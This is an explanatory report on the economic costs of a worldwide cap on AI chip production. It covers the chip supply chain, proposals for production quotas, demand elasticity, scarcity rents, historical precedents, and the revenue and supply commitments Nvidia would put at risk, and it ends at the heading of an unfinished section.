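# The economic costs of capping AI chip production for firms and chip-producing economies

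## What would a cap on AI chip production limit, and who earns money from the chips?

An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models in data centres, packaged with its own fast memory. A cap on AI chip production would be a legal limit on how many of these chips, or how much total computing power in chips, the industry may make in a year. Most proponents want a cap as part of a pause or slowdown in the development of the most powerful AI models. Training such a model takes thousands of AI chips, and very few companies can make the chips, so the factories are an obvious place to intervene. The direct loss would fall on those few companies, above all Nvidia in the United States, and on the economies of Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what a worldwide cap would cost, and any estimate has to start with what each firm earns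 from a chip.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia, for example, designs the B200 chip but owns no chip factory. AMD, its main rival, works the same way. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, Google with help from Broadcom, its long-standing partner, and Amazon with help from Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

The B200 design goes to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs). TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers 12 inches across and cuts them into pieces. Each B200 needs two pieces of roughly 800 square millimetres, and Epoch AI assumes that only 40% to 70% of such pieces work. TSMC prints the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes.

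SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the only makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. They buy machines from ASML too. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a packaging process called CoWoS. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, finds no alternative to CoWoS at comparable scale or yield. If a finished package fails its test, the processor pieces and memory inside it are scrapped.

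Epoch AI's model assumes that TSMC finishes the processor wafers about ten weeks before the chip is sold, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale. A cap would therefore affect orders at TSMC and the memory makers a couple of months before it affected Nvidia's sales.

Finally, server makers mount the chips in racks with ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and cooling. The buyers are mostly hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Neoclouds, smaller firms such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, buy many of the rest.

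### How the price divides

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* also estimates that Nvidia's gross margin on the chip, the share of the price left after production costs, is about 80%. A production cost of $6,400 and a margin of 80% imply a price of about $32,000. The illustrative table is calculated from these figures.

| Part of the price | Who receives it | Dollars per B200 | Share of price |
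|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | 2,900 | 9% |
| Packaging | TSMC | 1,100 | 3% |
| Processor pieces | TSMC | up to 960 | up to 3% |
| Failed packages, power parts, board, testing | the same firms and smaller suppliers | about 1,450 | 5% |
| Gross margin | Nvidia | about 25,600 | 80% |

These numbers are less certain than they look in the table. Epoch AI leaves out research and software costs, which Nvidia pays out of its margin. It also expects Nvidia's actual margin to be lower because Nvidia sells most chips of this generation inside larger assemblies that probably have lower margins. ASML has no row of its own because TSMC and the memory makers recover the price of its EUV machines over years, through what they charge for wafers and memory.

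Memory makers' share of spending on AI chip components has been growing. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of component spending for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025.

Prices for Nvidia's newer Rubin generation are analysts' estimates, but they show a similar pattern. Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack of 72 Rubin chips costs about $7.8 million, compared with about $4 million for its predecessor, and that memory of all kinds makes up around a quarter of the total, Tom's Hardware reported. PC Gamer noted that this is the price a cloud company pays and that Nvidia's own cost is lower. The Rubin chips themselves account for almost $4 million of the rack's price, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. Server makers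 are struggling to hold a 10% margin, according to 3DTested's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*, which draws on the trade paper DigiTimes.

### Sales, profit and value added

Adding up the yearly sales of Nvidia, TSMC, SK Hynix, ASML and the server makers would greatly overstate the amount at stake, because one firm's sales are the next firm's costs.

Suppliers sell Nvidia about $6,400 of parts and services for each B200, which Nvidia sells for $32,000. If a server maker then resells the chip at a 10% margin, the final buyer pays about $35,600. The three sets of sales add up to $74,000, more than the final buyer pays, because parts such as memory are counted in each firm's sales.

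Sales also depend on who buys the memory modules. In analysts' figures on Longport, an investor site, the same Rubin rack costs about $7.8 million if Nvidia buys certain modules and resells them at a 70% gross margin, and about $6.7 million if the cloud company buys them directly.

Value added, which is a firm's sales minus the inputs it bought from others, avoids the problem. In the example, it is $6,400 for the suppliers and the firms that supply them, $25,600 for Nvidia and $3,600 for the server maker, which add up to the $35,600 the buyer paid. Value added consists mainly of wages, profits and the wear on machines, and it is what counts towards a country's GDP. Taiwan's loss from a cap would therefore be smaller than TSMC's lost sales, since part of those sales pays for imported machines and materials. For shareholders, the right measure is profit. If Nvidia sells one fewer B200, it loses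 $32,000 of revenue but avoids spending $6,400 on parts.

Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own use, which makes the total earned from AI chips harder to measure. Google does not pay Nvidia's margin on these chips, so much of its gain from them comes as lower data-centre costs, which do not appear in any chip company's accounts.

### Proposals for a cap

The idea of slowing a technology by restricting chip production predates the current AI boom. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Slowing Moore's Law* that global regulation of chip plants could delay the emulation of human brains on computers. But Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in only two.

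One proposal comes from *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). Under an international agreement, countries or blocs such as the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would give their own manufacturers quotas for high-performance chips. Chipmakers would need a licence to produce above a set threshold. A firm that broke its quota could face fines, lose its licence, or lose access to lithography machines and design software.

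The paper names two models for a cap, the US Drug Enforcement Administration's yearly production quotas for controlled substances and OPEC's coordination of its members' oil output. It also mentions the American payments to farmers, from 1933, for growing less. Drug quotas and OPEC's limits would lead to rather different caps, because the quotas are based on projected legitimate use, while OPEC's members limit output with their own income in mind. Taiwan and South Korea would most want to know the ceiling and how it would be divided among countries, but the section on production controls gives no figure for the first and no rule for the second.

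The other is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let chip production continue under monitoring. Inspectors would track each new chip from fabrication to a declared data centre, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, could also limit total yearly production. The limit would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses.

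In this draft, a ban on all new AI chips is the fallback if monitoring and smuggling prevention prove infeasible. Scher and colleagues concede that a ban would mean losing the value of the chips in all applications unrelated to AI research and development. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat a worldwide moratorium on chip production as a plan in its own right. They see its simplicity as an advantage, because rival states would only have to check that nobody is making new cutting-edge chips, which is easier than checking how existing chips are used.

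Other plans would limit computing power or data centres instead of chip production. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a plan that relies on chip tracking and monitored data centres. Chip factories would have to register and accept inspections, and AI companies would face a common ceiling on computing power, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. In Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, the investor Albert Wenger proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. Either plan could substantially reduce demand for chips without a quota on chip production.

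As of early December 2026, no country had a law capping AI chip production. The latest American rule, from November, concerns buyers and gives the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which of them warrant extra safeguards (Wang, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, 2026). It restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

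US law came closest to a quantity limit with the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which has since been rescinded. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes its strict caps on the chips that a middle tier of countries could obtain. Nvidia could still make as many chips as it liked and sell them elsewhere. A production cap does not look imminent either. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) recounts that President Trump rejected even the general slowdown that AI executives called for in September 2026.

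### Counting chips or counting computing power

A cap on the number of chips would become looser than a cap on total computing power as chips improved, even if the two started at the same level. Astral Codex Ten puts the fall in the price of a chip's computing power at 30% a year. If the price per chip stayed level, each new chip would then do about 1.4 times as much as one from the year before. After three years, an industry limited to today's number of chips could be selling nearly three times today's computing power, while one limited to today's computing power would need only about a third as many chips.

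Which firms lose depends on whether the cap limits the number of chips or their computing power. A limit on the number of chips would reward bigger chips with more components. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the later B200 has 192, and Rubin has 288, so SK Hynix and Samsung could keep selling more memory even if the number of chips never rose. A limit on computing power would only partly prevent this, since memory does not count as computing power. It would hurt TSMC more, because better designs would provide the permitted computing power with fewer wafers.

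A cap would also need to define computing power. Scher and colleagues use the H100-equivalent, based on the H100's 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. But new chips do not always improve equally at every level of precision. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* shows that the B300 performs 1.5 times as many 4-bit operations per second as the B200, but no more 16-bit ones. A factory that switched from B200s to B300s would therefore use 50% more of its quota per chip if the cap counted 4-bit operations, but no more if it counted 16-bit operations.

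MIRI's draft reduces the problem by restricting research on better chips as well as their production. If chip designs don't improve, the two kinds of cap are nearly the same. The research restrictions would add to the losses of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, whose engineers would have much less to do.

### Freeze, half and halt

The proposals don't specify the size of the cap, so this report compares the costs of three example caps, called a freeze, a half and a halt. The freeze holds yearly AI chip output at its latest level, the half cuts it to 50% of that level, and the halt stops production. Each cap applies worldwide for three years. All three assume today's chip designs, so total computing power produced rises and falls with the number of chips.

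How much output a cap removes depends on how much the industry would have made without it. The next table shows the share of three years' output that each example removes if the industry would otherwise not have grown, and if it would have grown by 50% a year, an arbitrary rate.

| Example cap | Output lost if no growth | Output lost if 50% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 0% | 58% |
| Half | 50% | 79% |
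| Halt | 100% | 100% |

Freezing chip production at its current level would cost nothing in a stagnant industry, but in a fast-growing one it would remove more than half of the chips that would otherwise be made. Growth also narrows the gap between freezing production and halving it, measured as a share of the output expected without a cap. Most of the argument about what a freeze would cost is therefore about future growth.

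None of the three would apply to chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and under a halt these would keep running until they wore out. Scher and colleagues say AI chips usually last only a few years, so a three-year halt would noticeably reduce the world's computing power.

A permanent cap would cost firms more than a temporary one at the same level. A firm that expects to resume production can keep its engineers, machines and half-built plants. Leaving them idle costs money, but some of the firm's sales are only delayed. If the cap is permanent, the firm has to write off whatever it cannot use for other chips, and its shareholders also lose profits in every later year.

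Firms might not know whether a cap would be temporary or permanent. MIRI's agreement could last for decades. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which considers limits on training rather than production, recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. Finke also warns that AI developers who felt sure of the end date would spend the period preparing for a surge. Chipmakers could do the same by finishing new factories while their output stayed flat. But if they expected governments to renew the cap, they would have little reason to build, and a three-year freeze could cost them nearly as much as a permanent one.

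## When does limiting output lower the sellers' income, and when does it raise it?

A cap on AI chip production raises the price because buyers compete for fewer chips, so sellers lose sales but earn more on each chip. Whether their revenue rises or falls depends on how sharply buyers cut back as the price goes up. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Revenue rises if the elasticity is below 1, because the higher price more than makes up for the lost sales, and falls if it is above 1.

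### Halving output at different elasticities

If the elasticity has the same value, e, at every price, the price at which buyers take Q chips is proportional to Q^(−1/e). Revenue is price times quantity, so it is proportional to Q × Q^(−1/e), or Q^(1−1/e).

If demand has a constant price elasticity of e (in absolute value), a cap that halves output multiplies revenue by 0.5^(1 − 1/e). When e is 0.5, revenue doubles because the price quadruples. When e is 1, revenue stays the same. When e is 2, revenue falls by about 29%.

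Profit falls less than revenue, or rises more, because sellers don't pay to make the chips they no longer produce. The illustrative table assumes that each chip costs 20% of the starting price to make, as Epoch AI estimates for Nvidia's B200, and that this cost does not change.

| Elasticity | Change in price | Change in revenue | Change in gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +300% | +100% | +138% |
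| 1 | +100% | 0% | +13% |
| 1.25 | +74% | −13% | −4% |
| 1.5 | +59% | −21% | −13% |
| 2 | +41% | −29% | −24% |

The calculation works best for modest cuts. If the elasticity stayed at a fixed value below 1, revenue would grow without limit as output approached zero, which is impossible because buyers have limited money. If production stops entirely, sellers of new chips earn nothing, whatever the elasticity.

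A freeze can raise the revenue of sellers such as Nvidia above today's level and still leave it far below what it would otherwise have been. Suppose that without a freeze, chip sales would grow by 50% a year at a steady price, reaching 3.4 times today's volume in the third year. If the price elasticity of demand is 2, freezing output at today's level would raise both the price and revenue by 84% by then, but revenue would be 46% lower than without the freeze.

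### One strong seller or several competing ones

A firm with strong market power would not keep its price at a level where the elasticity of demand is below 1. Raising the price would increase its revenue and lower its production costs, so it would keep raising the price until demand became elastic. Such a firm already limits its output to the most profitable amount, so a government that makes it cut further lowers its profit.

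Under the textbook rule, a firm's profit is highest when its margin, as a share of the price, equals 1/e, where e is the price elasticity of demand. Nvidia's margin of about 80% would imply an elasticity of 1.25. At that elasticity, halving output lowers gross profit by only 4%, because a 74% price rise makes up for most of the lost sales.

The figure of 1.25 is only a rough guide. The rule assumes that Nvidia can obtain as many chips as it wants to sell. In 2026 it cannot, so the same margin would imply a higher elasticity. The rule also describes demand for Nvidia's chips alone. If only Nvidia raised its prices, some customers would switch to AMD or Google, but a cap on all AI chips would restrict those suppliers too. Overall demand for AI chips is therefore less elastic than demand for Nvidia's, and Nvidia might gain from an industry-wide cut even if it would lose by cutting alone.

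SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sell products that are much more alike. A memory maker that cuts output alone loses sales while its rivals sell at the higher price, so each produces more than would be best for the group. If a government makes all three cut output, they can all gain.

Limiting output can greatly raise sellers' profits even when it lowers their revenue. Flamm (1993), in *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy*, modelled the market for an early generation of DRAM, the working memory of computers, assuming an elasticity of 1.5. Fourteen competing firms would each earn $253 million over the product's five-year life, barely enough to cover an entry cost of $250 million. A single firm would process about a fifth as many wafers as the fourteen together and earn $29.4 billion, about eight times their combined total. Its revenue would be about 40% lower than theirs, by the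 formula above, but its costs would fall much further. Flamm adds that the loss to chip users from such a cartel can greatly exceed the sellers' gain.

A limit can raise profits even if it doesn't force firms to cut output. Krishna, in *What Do Voluntary Export Restraints Do?*, considers two firms with competing products, one of which is barred from selling more than it already does. The other can then raise its price without losing all its customers to its rival, and both firms earn higher profits. A freeze in a stagnant market could have a similar effect on Nvidia and AMD, since neither could win many customers by undercutting the other.

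### What if large training runs stop too?

All these results assume that buyers want as many chips as before. But the pause or slowdown that usually goes with a cap would probably include a ban on large training runs. This would reduce demand for chips at every price, so the cap would create less scarcity.

The size of the reduction depends on how computing power is split between training models and running them for users (inference). *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the American think tank IFP, says that inference should account for up to two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026. In September, when calls for a slowdown sent chip shares down, analysts at the broker Bernstein argued that inference now drives more of the demand for chips and that this demand exceeds supply, according to Caixin's *Global Chip and AI Stocks Fall* (2026).

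If inference accounts for two-thirds of chip demand and a ban eliminates the rest, buyers want a third fewer chips at any given price. The next table shows the effect of this drop in demand when a cap halves output.

| Elasticity | Revenue change, half only | Revenue change, half plus training ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +100% | −11% |
| 1 | 0% | −33% |
| 2 | −29% | −42% |

At the lowest elasticity, the ban turns a large gain into a loss. In a stagnant market, a freeze would have no effect, because buyers would want fewer chips than it allowed. Sellers would lose a third of their sales with no rise in price to compensate.

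The immediate effect of a ban on the largest training runs would probably be less than a third, since AI companies also use chips for smaller experiments and could switch some chips to inference. The effect might grow over three years, because customers may find fewer new uses for models that have stopped improving.

### How buyers respond to higher prices

There seems to be no published estimate of the price elasticity of demand for AI chips, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is hard to interpret. According to IFP, the typical price of renting an Nvidia H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later, although older chips usually get cheaper to rent. Cloud companies still had no trouble keeping them in use. That is consistent with a low elasticity, but also with a higher one, because demand was growing quickly at the same time.

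Some customers have reportedly offered TSMC double its regular wafer prices. These offers are weak evidence of what they would pay for finished chips, because processor dies make up at most 3% of a B200's price. Doubling the cost of the dies would barely change the chip's price.

Demand for one model of chip can be very elastic, even if demand for computing power is not, because buyers can switch to a better model. Sales of new H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025 as the newer Blackwell chips became available, and Nvidia was left with about 700,000 H200s in stock.

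Demand also tends to become more elastic over time, as buyers find ways to use less. Bornstein and Bedi argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) that American export controls pushed Chinese developers such as DeepSeek towards models that need less computation. Under a three-year cap, developers everywhere would have the same incentive, so sellers would probably do best in the first year.

### Who collects the scarcity rent?

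Scarcity rent is the extra profit that sellers earn because a limit on output pushes the price above the cost of production. Suppose halving output doubles the price of a B200 from $32,000 to $64,000, as it would at an elasticity of 1. If governments give the production permits to chip designers for free, Nvidia keeps the extra $32,000 per chip.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that governments give quotas to manufacturers instead. TSMC could then charge Nvidia far more for wafers. Wafers are such a small part of a chip's price that Nvidia would pay several times the present rate rather than go without. But TSMC could not take all the profit, because it needs designs for chips that sell for $64,000 and Nvidia has most of those designs, so the two would have to bargain. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would be in TSMC's position if a cap applied to high-bandwidth memory.

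A cap could also take away scarcity rent that firms already earn. Every main stage of production is short of capacity, according to IFP. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for its 3-nanometre wafers was three times what it could supply. All three memory makers had sold their high-bandwidth memory for 2026, and Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's CoWoS packaging. If governments halved processor output, the memory makers would have plenty of spare capacity and would have to compete for orders. Processor permits would be scarce instead of memory, and the memory makers would not own any.

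Governments could collect the rent by auctioning the permits. If permits sold for $32,000 per chip, Nvidia would make the same $25,600 on each B200 as before but sell half as many, so its gross profit would fall by half. If the permits were free, the same cap would raise its gross profit by 13%. How governments allocate permits can therefore matter more to Nvidia than the elasticity does. With only a few large bidders, though, an auction might raise much less than the full rent.

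Letting firms trade permits mainly affects who makes the chips. A firm that receives a free permit gets the permit's value whether it uses it or sells it. If the cap limits the number of chips, Nvidia would probably buy permits from makers of cheaper chips, because it earns more per chip.

Bornstein and Bedi propose tradable allowances for AI computation rather than chip production, but the choices are similar. They note that the emissions trading systems of the EU, China, California and South Korea give allowances away, partly to stop companies from moving elsewhere. A common method, grandfathering, gives each company allowances for a fixed share of its past emissions. If a cap halved chip production, grandfathering would let each chipmaker produce 50% of its past output, so firms that expected the cap would want to produce as much as possible beforehand. Free allowances would also compensate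 chipmakers for some of their losses.

If sellers kept their list prices and rationed the chips, the rent would go to the customers lucky enough to get some.

### Japanese cars, 1981

In 1981 Japan agreed, under American pressure, to limit its car exports to the United States. The limit was about 1.83 million vehicles a year at first and about 2.5 million from 1985. Japan's trade ministry, MITI, gave the export rights to Japanese carmakers, roughly in line with their market shares.

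*Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* (Levinsohn, Berry and Pakes, 1999) evaluates the limits on Japanese car exports up to 1990 by estimating the tax per car that would have had the same effect on prices. According to the results reproduced in Rysman's *Structural Econometrics in Industrial Organization* (2009), the equivalent tax was close to zero from 1981 to 1983, about $400 in 1984, and $1,558 in 1987. Japanese carmakers' profits rose, which Rysman attributes to the limit giving them the outcome a cartel would have chosen.

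The large figures for the late 1980s need some caution. From 1987 Japan exported fewer cars than the limit allowed, almost 600,000 fewer in 1990, so something else, such as the stronger yen, may have been raising prices. The early figures are small and easier to explain, because a recession and very high interest rates had already weakened demand, and carmakers had a reason to fill their allocations anyway, to keep them. An AI chip freeze that began in a slump might be just as harmless at first.

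Other estimates of the early years are higher. *The cost of the voluntary export restraint of Japanese automobile exports*, a thesis, puts the cost to American consumers at $8.9 billion from 1981 to 1984, and the gain to American carmakers at only $403 million. Most of the money seems to have gone to Japan. Cato Institute's *Biden's New China Tariffs* cites an estimate that Japanese carmakers received 80% of what higher prices for Japanese cars cost consumers. With a tariff, the US Treasury would have received much of that money.

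Japanese firms also responded to the export limit by selling better cars. *Voluntary Export Restraint*, a study of the limit's first year, attributes about two-thirds of the rise in import prices to better quality and only one-third to higher prices for cars of the same quality. A cap on the number of chips would similarly encourage firms to make bigger chips.

The car limit covered only Japanese exports to the United States. American buyers could choose a Ford or a Volkswagen instead, and Japanese firms could build cars in the United States. A worldwide cap on AI chips would leave buyers without such alternatives, so prices would probably rise more.

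### Memory chips, 1986

The closest precedent in the chip industry is an agreement the US and Japan signed in September 1986. Demand for memory chips had collapsed in 1985, and American chipmakers had accused their Japanese rivals of selling below cost. Under the agreement, the US Commerce Department set a minimum price for each Japanese firm, and MITI, Japan's trade ministry, tried to raise prices by holding down output.

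*The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin 1996) reports that Japanese firms preferred limiting output to facing American import duties because it let them keep the scarcity rent. But many at first ignored Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). In February 1987 MITI recommended a 10% cut in output, and in April the United States imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods. After that, firms largely complied.

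The price of a 256-kilobit DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, according to Irwin's longer account, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*. Memory chips of that age normally become much cheaper. Japanese firms reportedly made $1.2 billion in 1988 on the newer 1-megabit chips alone. Irwin also cites a rough calculation that foreign producers gained $835 million from the agreement and American producers gained $260 million, while chip buyers lost $1.2 billion.

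At Flamm's elasticity of 1.5, a 10% cut in output would raise the price by about 7%, so the cut cannot by itself explain a 59% rise. Irwin attributes the rise mainly to a boom in computer sales, together with the output cuts, which by then had also held back investment in new factories. Flamm adds misjudged demand and collusion among producers as possible causes. The agreement clearly helped the sellers, but it is uncertain how much of their profit it caused.

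The agreement set minimum prices for both DRAM and EPROM, another type of memory, but only DRAM prices rose sharply. Japanese firms made 82% of 256-kilobit DRAMs in 1986, whereas several American firms were still making EPROMs, so production cuts in Japan had much less effect on the EPROM market.

Voluntary limits on output had failed before. In September 1981 NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu each announced a freeze on their production of a new DRAM, and within months Oki and Mitsubishi had announced increases. Flamm finds that before 1986 such restraint succeeded only after politicians or officials stepped in. Under a legally binding cap on AI chips, memory makers would not have to rely on their rivals' voluntary restraint from the start.

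Unlike the makers of AI chips, memory chip makers in 1986 were competing hard and had just suffered heavy losses, so they had much to gain from higher prices. They also had competitors outside the agreement. Higher prices helped Samsung and other South Korean firms enter the market faster, which Japanese producers came to regret. A worldwide AI chip cap would give outsiders no such opening unless a country with its own chip industry, such as China, refused to join.

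### Memory chips, 2023

Memory makers cut output in 2023 without any agreement between governments. DRAM revenue had fallen by more than 30% in the last quarter of 2022, according to I-Connect007's *Global DRAM Revenue Fell by More Than 30% for 4Q22*, and the industry expected losses. Micron and SK Hynix were already cutting when Samsung, the largest producer, joined them in April.

Shares in Samsung's rivals Micron and Western Digital rose by more than 8% immediately after Samsung announced its production cut, according to Barchart's *A Cut in Chip Production by Samsung Electronics May Ease Supply Glut*. Memory prices hardly moved. The spot price of one common DRAM chip rose by 0.78%, its first increase in over a year, according to Hwang, Kim and Choi's *DRAM prices rebound on Samsung output cut; earlier recovery eyed* (2023). DRAM prices overall kept falling until the last quarter of 2023,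 eight quarters after the decline began, according to TrendForce's *Can Memory Prices Sustain the Upward Trend Next Year?* (2023). Customers and manufacturers had large stocks to use up first.

Revenue recovered sooner, rising by nearly 20% in the third quarter, according to I-Connect007's *Contract Prices Bottom Out in Q3, Reigniting Buyer Momentum*. The cuts were only part of the reason. SK Hynix's DRAM revenue grew fastest, at 34%. DRAMeXchange, a memory price service, reported that the company was selling more high-bandwidth memory for AI chips and more of the latest standard memory. Samsung's revenue grew by 16%, also helped by AI demand, but it still planned to deepen its production cut to 30% in the fourth quarter.

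A cap on AI chips would begin during a shortage rather than a glut, so few spare chips would be in stock and prices would probably rise within months. But the sellers would give up more than Samsung, which stopped making memory it could sell only at a loss. A cap would stop Nvidia from making chips on which it earns about 80%.

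## What would Nvidia and other chip designers lose?

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of the revenue, or 93%. Gaming chips, workstations and everything else made up the remaining $8.2 billion.

Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, up from $115.8 billion in the October quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. The next quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so weekly sales would rise by only about 4%. But Nvidia's forecasts can be cautious. Its August forecast for the October quarter was $108 billion, almost $8 billion too low. For fiscal 2028, which begins in February 2027, Nvidia has raised its forecast of revenue growth from about 70% to about 75%, according to EconoTimes'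 *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

### The three caps in fiscal 2028

At October's rate, Nvidia sells about $430 billion of data-centre products a year. A halt would remove nearly all of these sales, although Nvidia could still sell some networking equipment and software for existing data centres. A freeze would hold sales at today's level, so Nvidia would lose all of the expected growth.

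Nvidia's forecasts imply revenue of $424 billion in fiscal 2027 and about $740 billion in fiscal 2028. If data-centre sales keep their 93% share of revenue, they would make up about $690 billion of the fiscal 2028 total. The illustrative table shows how each cap would change that figure if it took effect at the start of the year.

The table assumes that the growth would come from selling more chips at today's prices, and that producing them costs 25% of today's price. The columns with a price rise assume a price elasticity of 2 and that Nvidia keeps all the extra revenue. On those assumptions, prices would rise by 27% if production were frozen and by 79% if it were halved.

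| Billions of dollars | Revenue, no price rise | Revenue, with price rise | Gross profit, no price rise | Gross profit, with price rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 690 | 690 | 518 | 518 |
| Freeze | 430 | 545 | 323 | 437 |
| Half | 215 | 385 | 161 | 331 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The price rise reduces the gross profit lost to a freeze from $195 billion to $81 billion. Under the half cap, Nvidia would earn slightly more gross profit than it does now, because demand would have grown so much in the meantime.

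However, if governments auctioned the permits, Nvidia might earn no more than shown in the columns without a price rise. A ban on large training runs would also hold prices down.

But an elasticity of 2 may understate the price rise, because buyers already want more chips than Nvidia can supply. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in August that demand was "much greater" than the 70% growth that supply allowed, Fortune (2026) reported.

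Nvidia's loss over three years depends mostly on how fast its sales would have grown after fiscal 2028 without a cap. If they had levelled off at $690 billion a year, a freeze with no price rise would cost Nvidia $780 billion of revenue, and a halt would cost about $2.1 trillion. If they had kept growing by 50% a year, the arbitrary rate used earlier, the same freeze would cost about $2 trillion and a halt about $3.3 trillion.

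The expected growth is far from certain, partly because Nvidia is helping its customers pay for it. In its August filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Nvidia (2026) disclosed $99 billion of investments in other companies and guarantees of up to $105 billion on OpenAI's leases at a planned data-centre site in Ohio. It also warned that some customers may struggle to find the land, power or capital to use its chips. If sales stagnated for these reasons, a freeze would cost Nvidia little or nothing.

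### Could Nvidia survive a halt?

Nvidia's other products bring in about $33 billion a year. Even at the company's average gross margin, this would leave about $25 billion to cover operating expenses of $37 billion. Nvidia would lose about $12 billion a year until it cut its spending on staff and computing. At the end of July it had $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities and $33 billion of debt, so it could probably cover these losses for three years.

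Governments would also lose tax revenue. Nvidia's income tax was $23.4 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, or 16.5% of its pre-tax profit. Its main segment, which includes data centres, has an operating margin of about 71%. At these rates, a halt would cost governments about $50 billion a year in tax from Nvidia alone.

### Paying for parts it could not use

The bigger threat to Nvidia's finances comes from its supply commitments, which are agreements to buy components and pay for factory capacity in future years. These have grown much faster than its sales, from $50.3 billion in October 2025, according to Boardroom Alpha, to $119 billion in April 2026. By October 2026 they had reached $390 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026).

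Nvidia had committed to spend $279 billion by the end of July. According to its August filing, it planned to spend $92 billion of that by January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and $12 billion later. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* attributes the increase in commitments since April mainly to memory purchases.

The estimates below show how much of this Nvidia would be unable to use if a cap began in February 2027 and prices for parts stayed the same. Nvidia's production costs for data-centre products now run at about $108 billion a year, if those products make up the same share of its costs as of its sales.

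- **Freeze:** Nvidia would need more parts each year than the July schedule commits it to buy, so it would have no surplus overall.
- **Half:** It would need about $54 billion of parts a year and would have about $65 billion too many over two years.
- **Halt:** It would have no use for any of the $187 billion of supplies due after January 2027.

The October total would probably give larger figures, since commitments rose by $111 billion in three months. The surplus would also be uneven. Memory makes up less than half of a B200's production cost, so if most of the commitments are for memory, Nvidia could have too much memory even under a freeze.

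Nvidia would probably not have to pay the full amount. According to the filing, it can cancel, reschedule or adjust some agreements before placing firm orders, although changes may cost extra. It could resell standard memory to makers of servers or PCs, but a worldwide halt would leave no buyers for high-bandwidth memory. Courts might also excuse Nvidia from some contracts if a new law made it illegal to use the parts, depending on the wording.

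Some suppliers are building capacity specifically for Nvidia. Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of the base layers on which chips sit, plans to expand its Nvidia-only capacity to more than 3.5 times its present level by the third quarter of 2028. A freeze in 2027 would make much of that expansion unnecessary, and Kinsus would have trouble filling the extra capacity with orders from other AI chip designers, because the cap would restrict them too.

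Any payment for unused parts would move part of the loss from suppliers to Nvidia. If Nvidia paid SK Hynix $10 billion for memory it never collected, Nvidia would be $10 billion worse off and SK Hynix $10 billion better off than if the contract had lapsed. An estimate of the total cost of a cap should therefore not add Nvidia's payments to the suppliers' lost sales.

Nvidia has also promised to rent up to $36 billion of computing capacity from cloud companies that buy its chips, if they don't find other customers for it. A cap could reduce this bill by making computing power scarce. But if governments also banned large training runs, the cloud companies might have more spare capacity, and Nvidia might have to pay for more of it.

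### The H20 restriction of 2025

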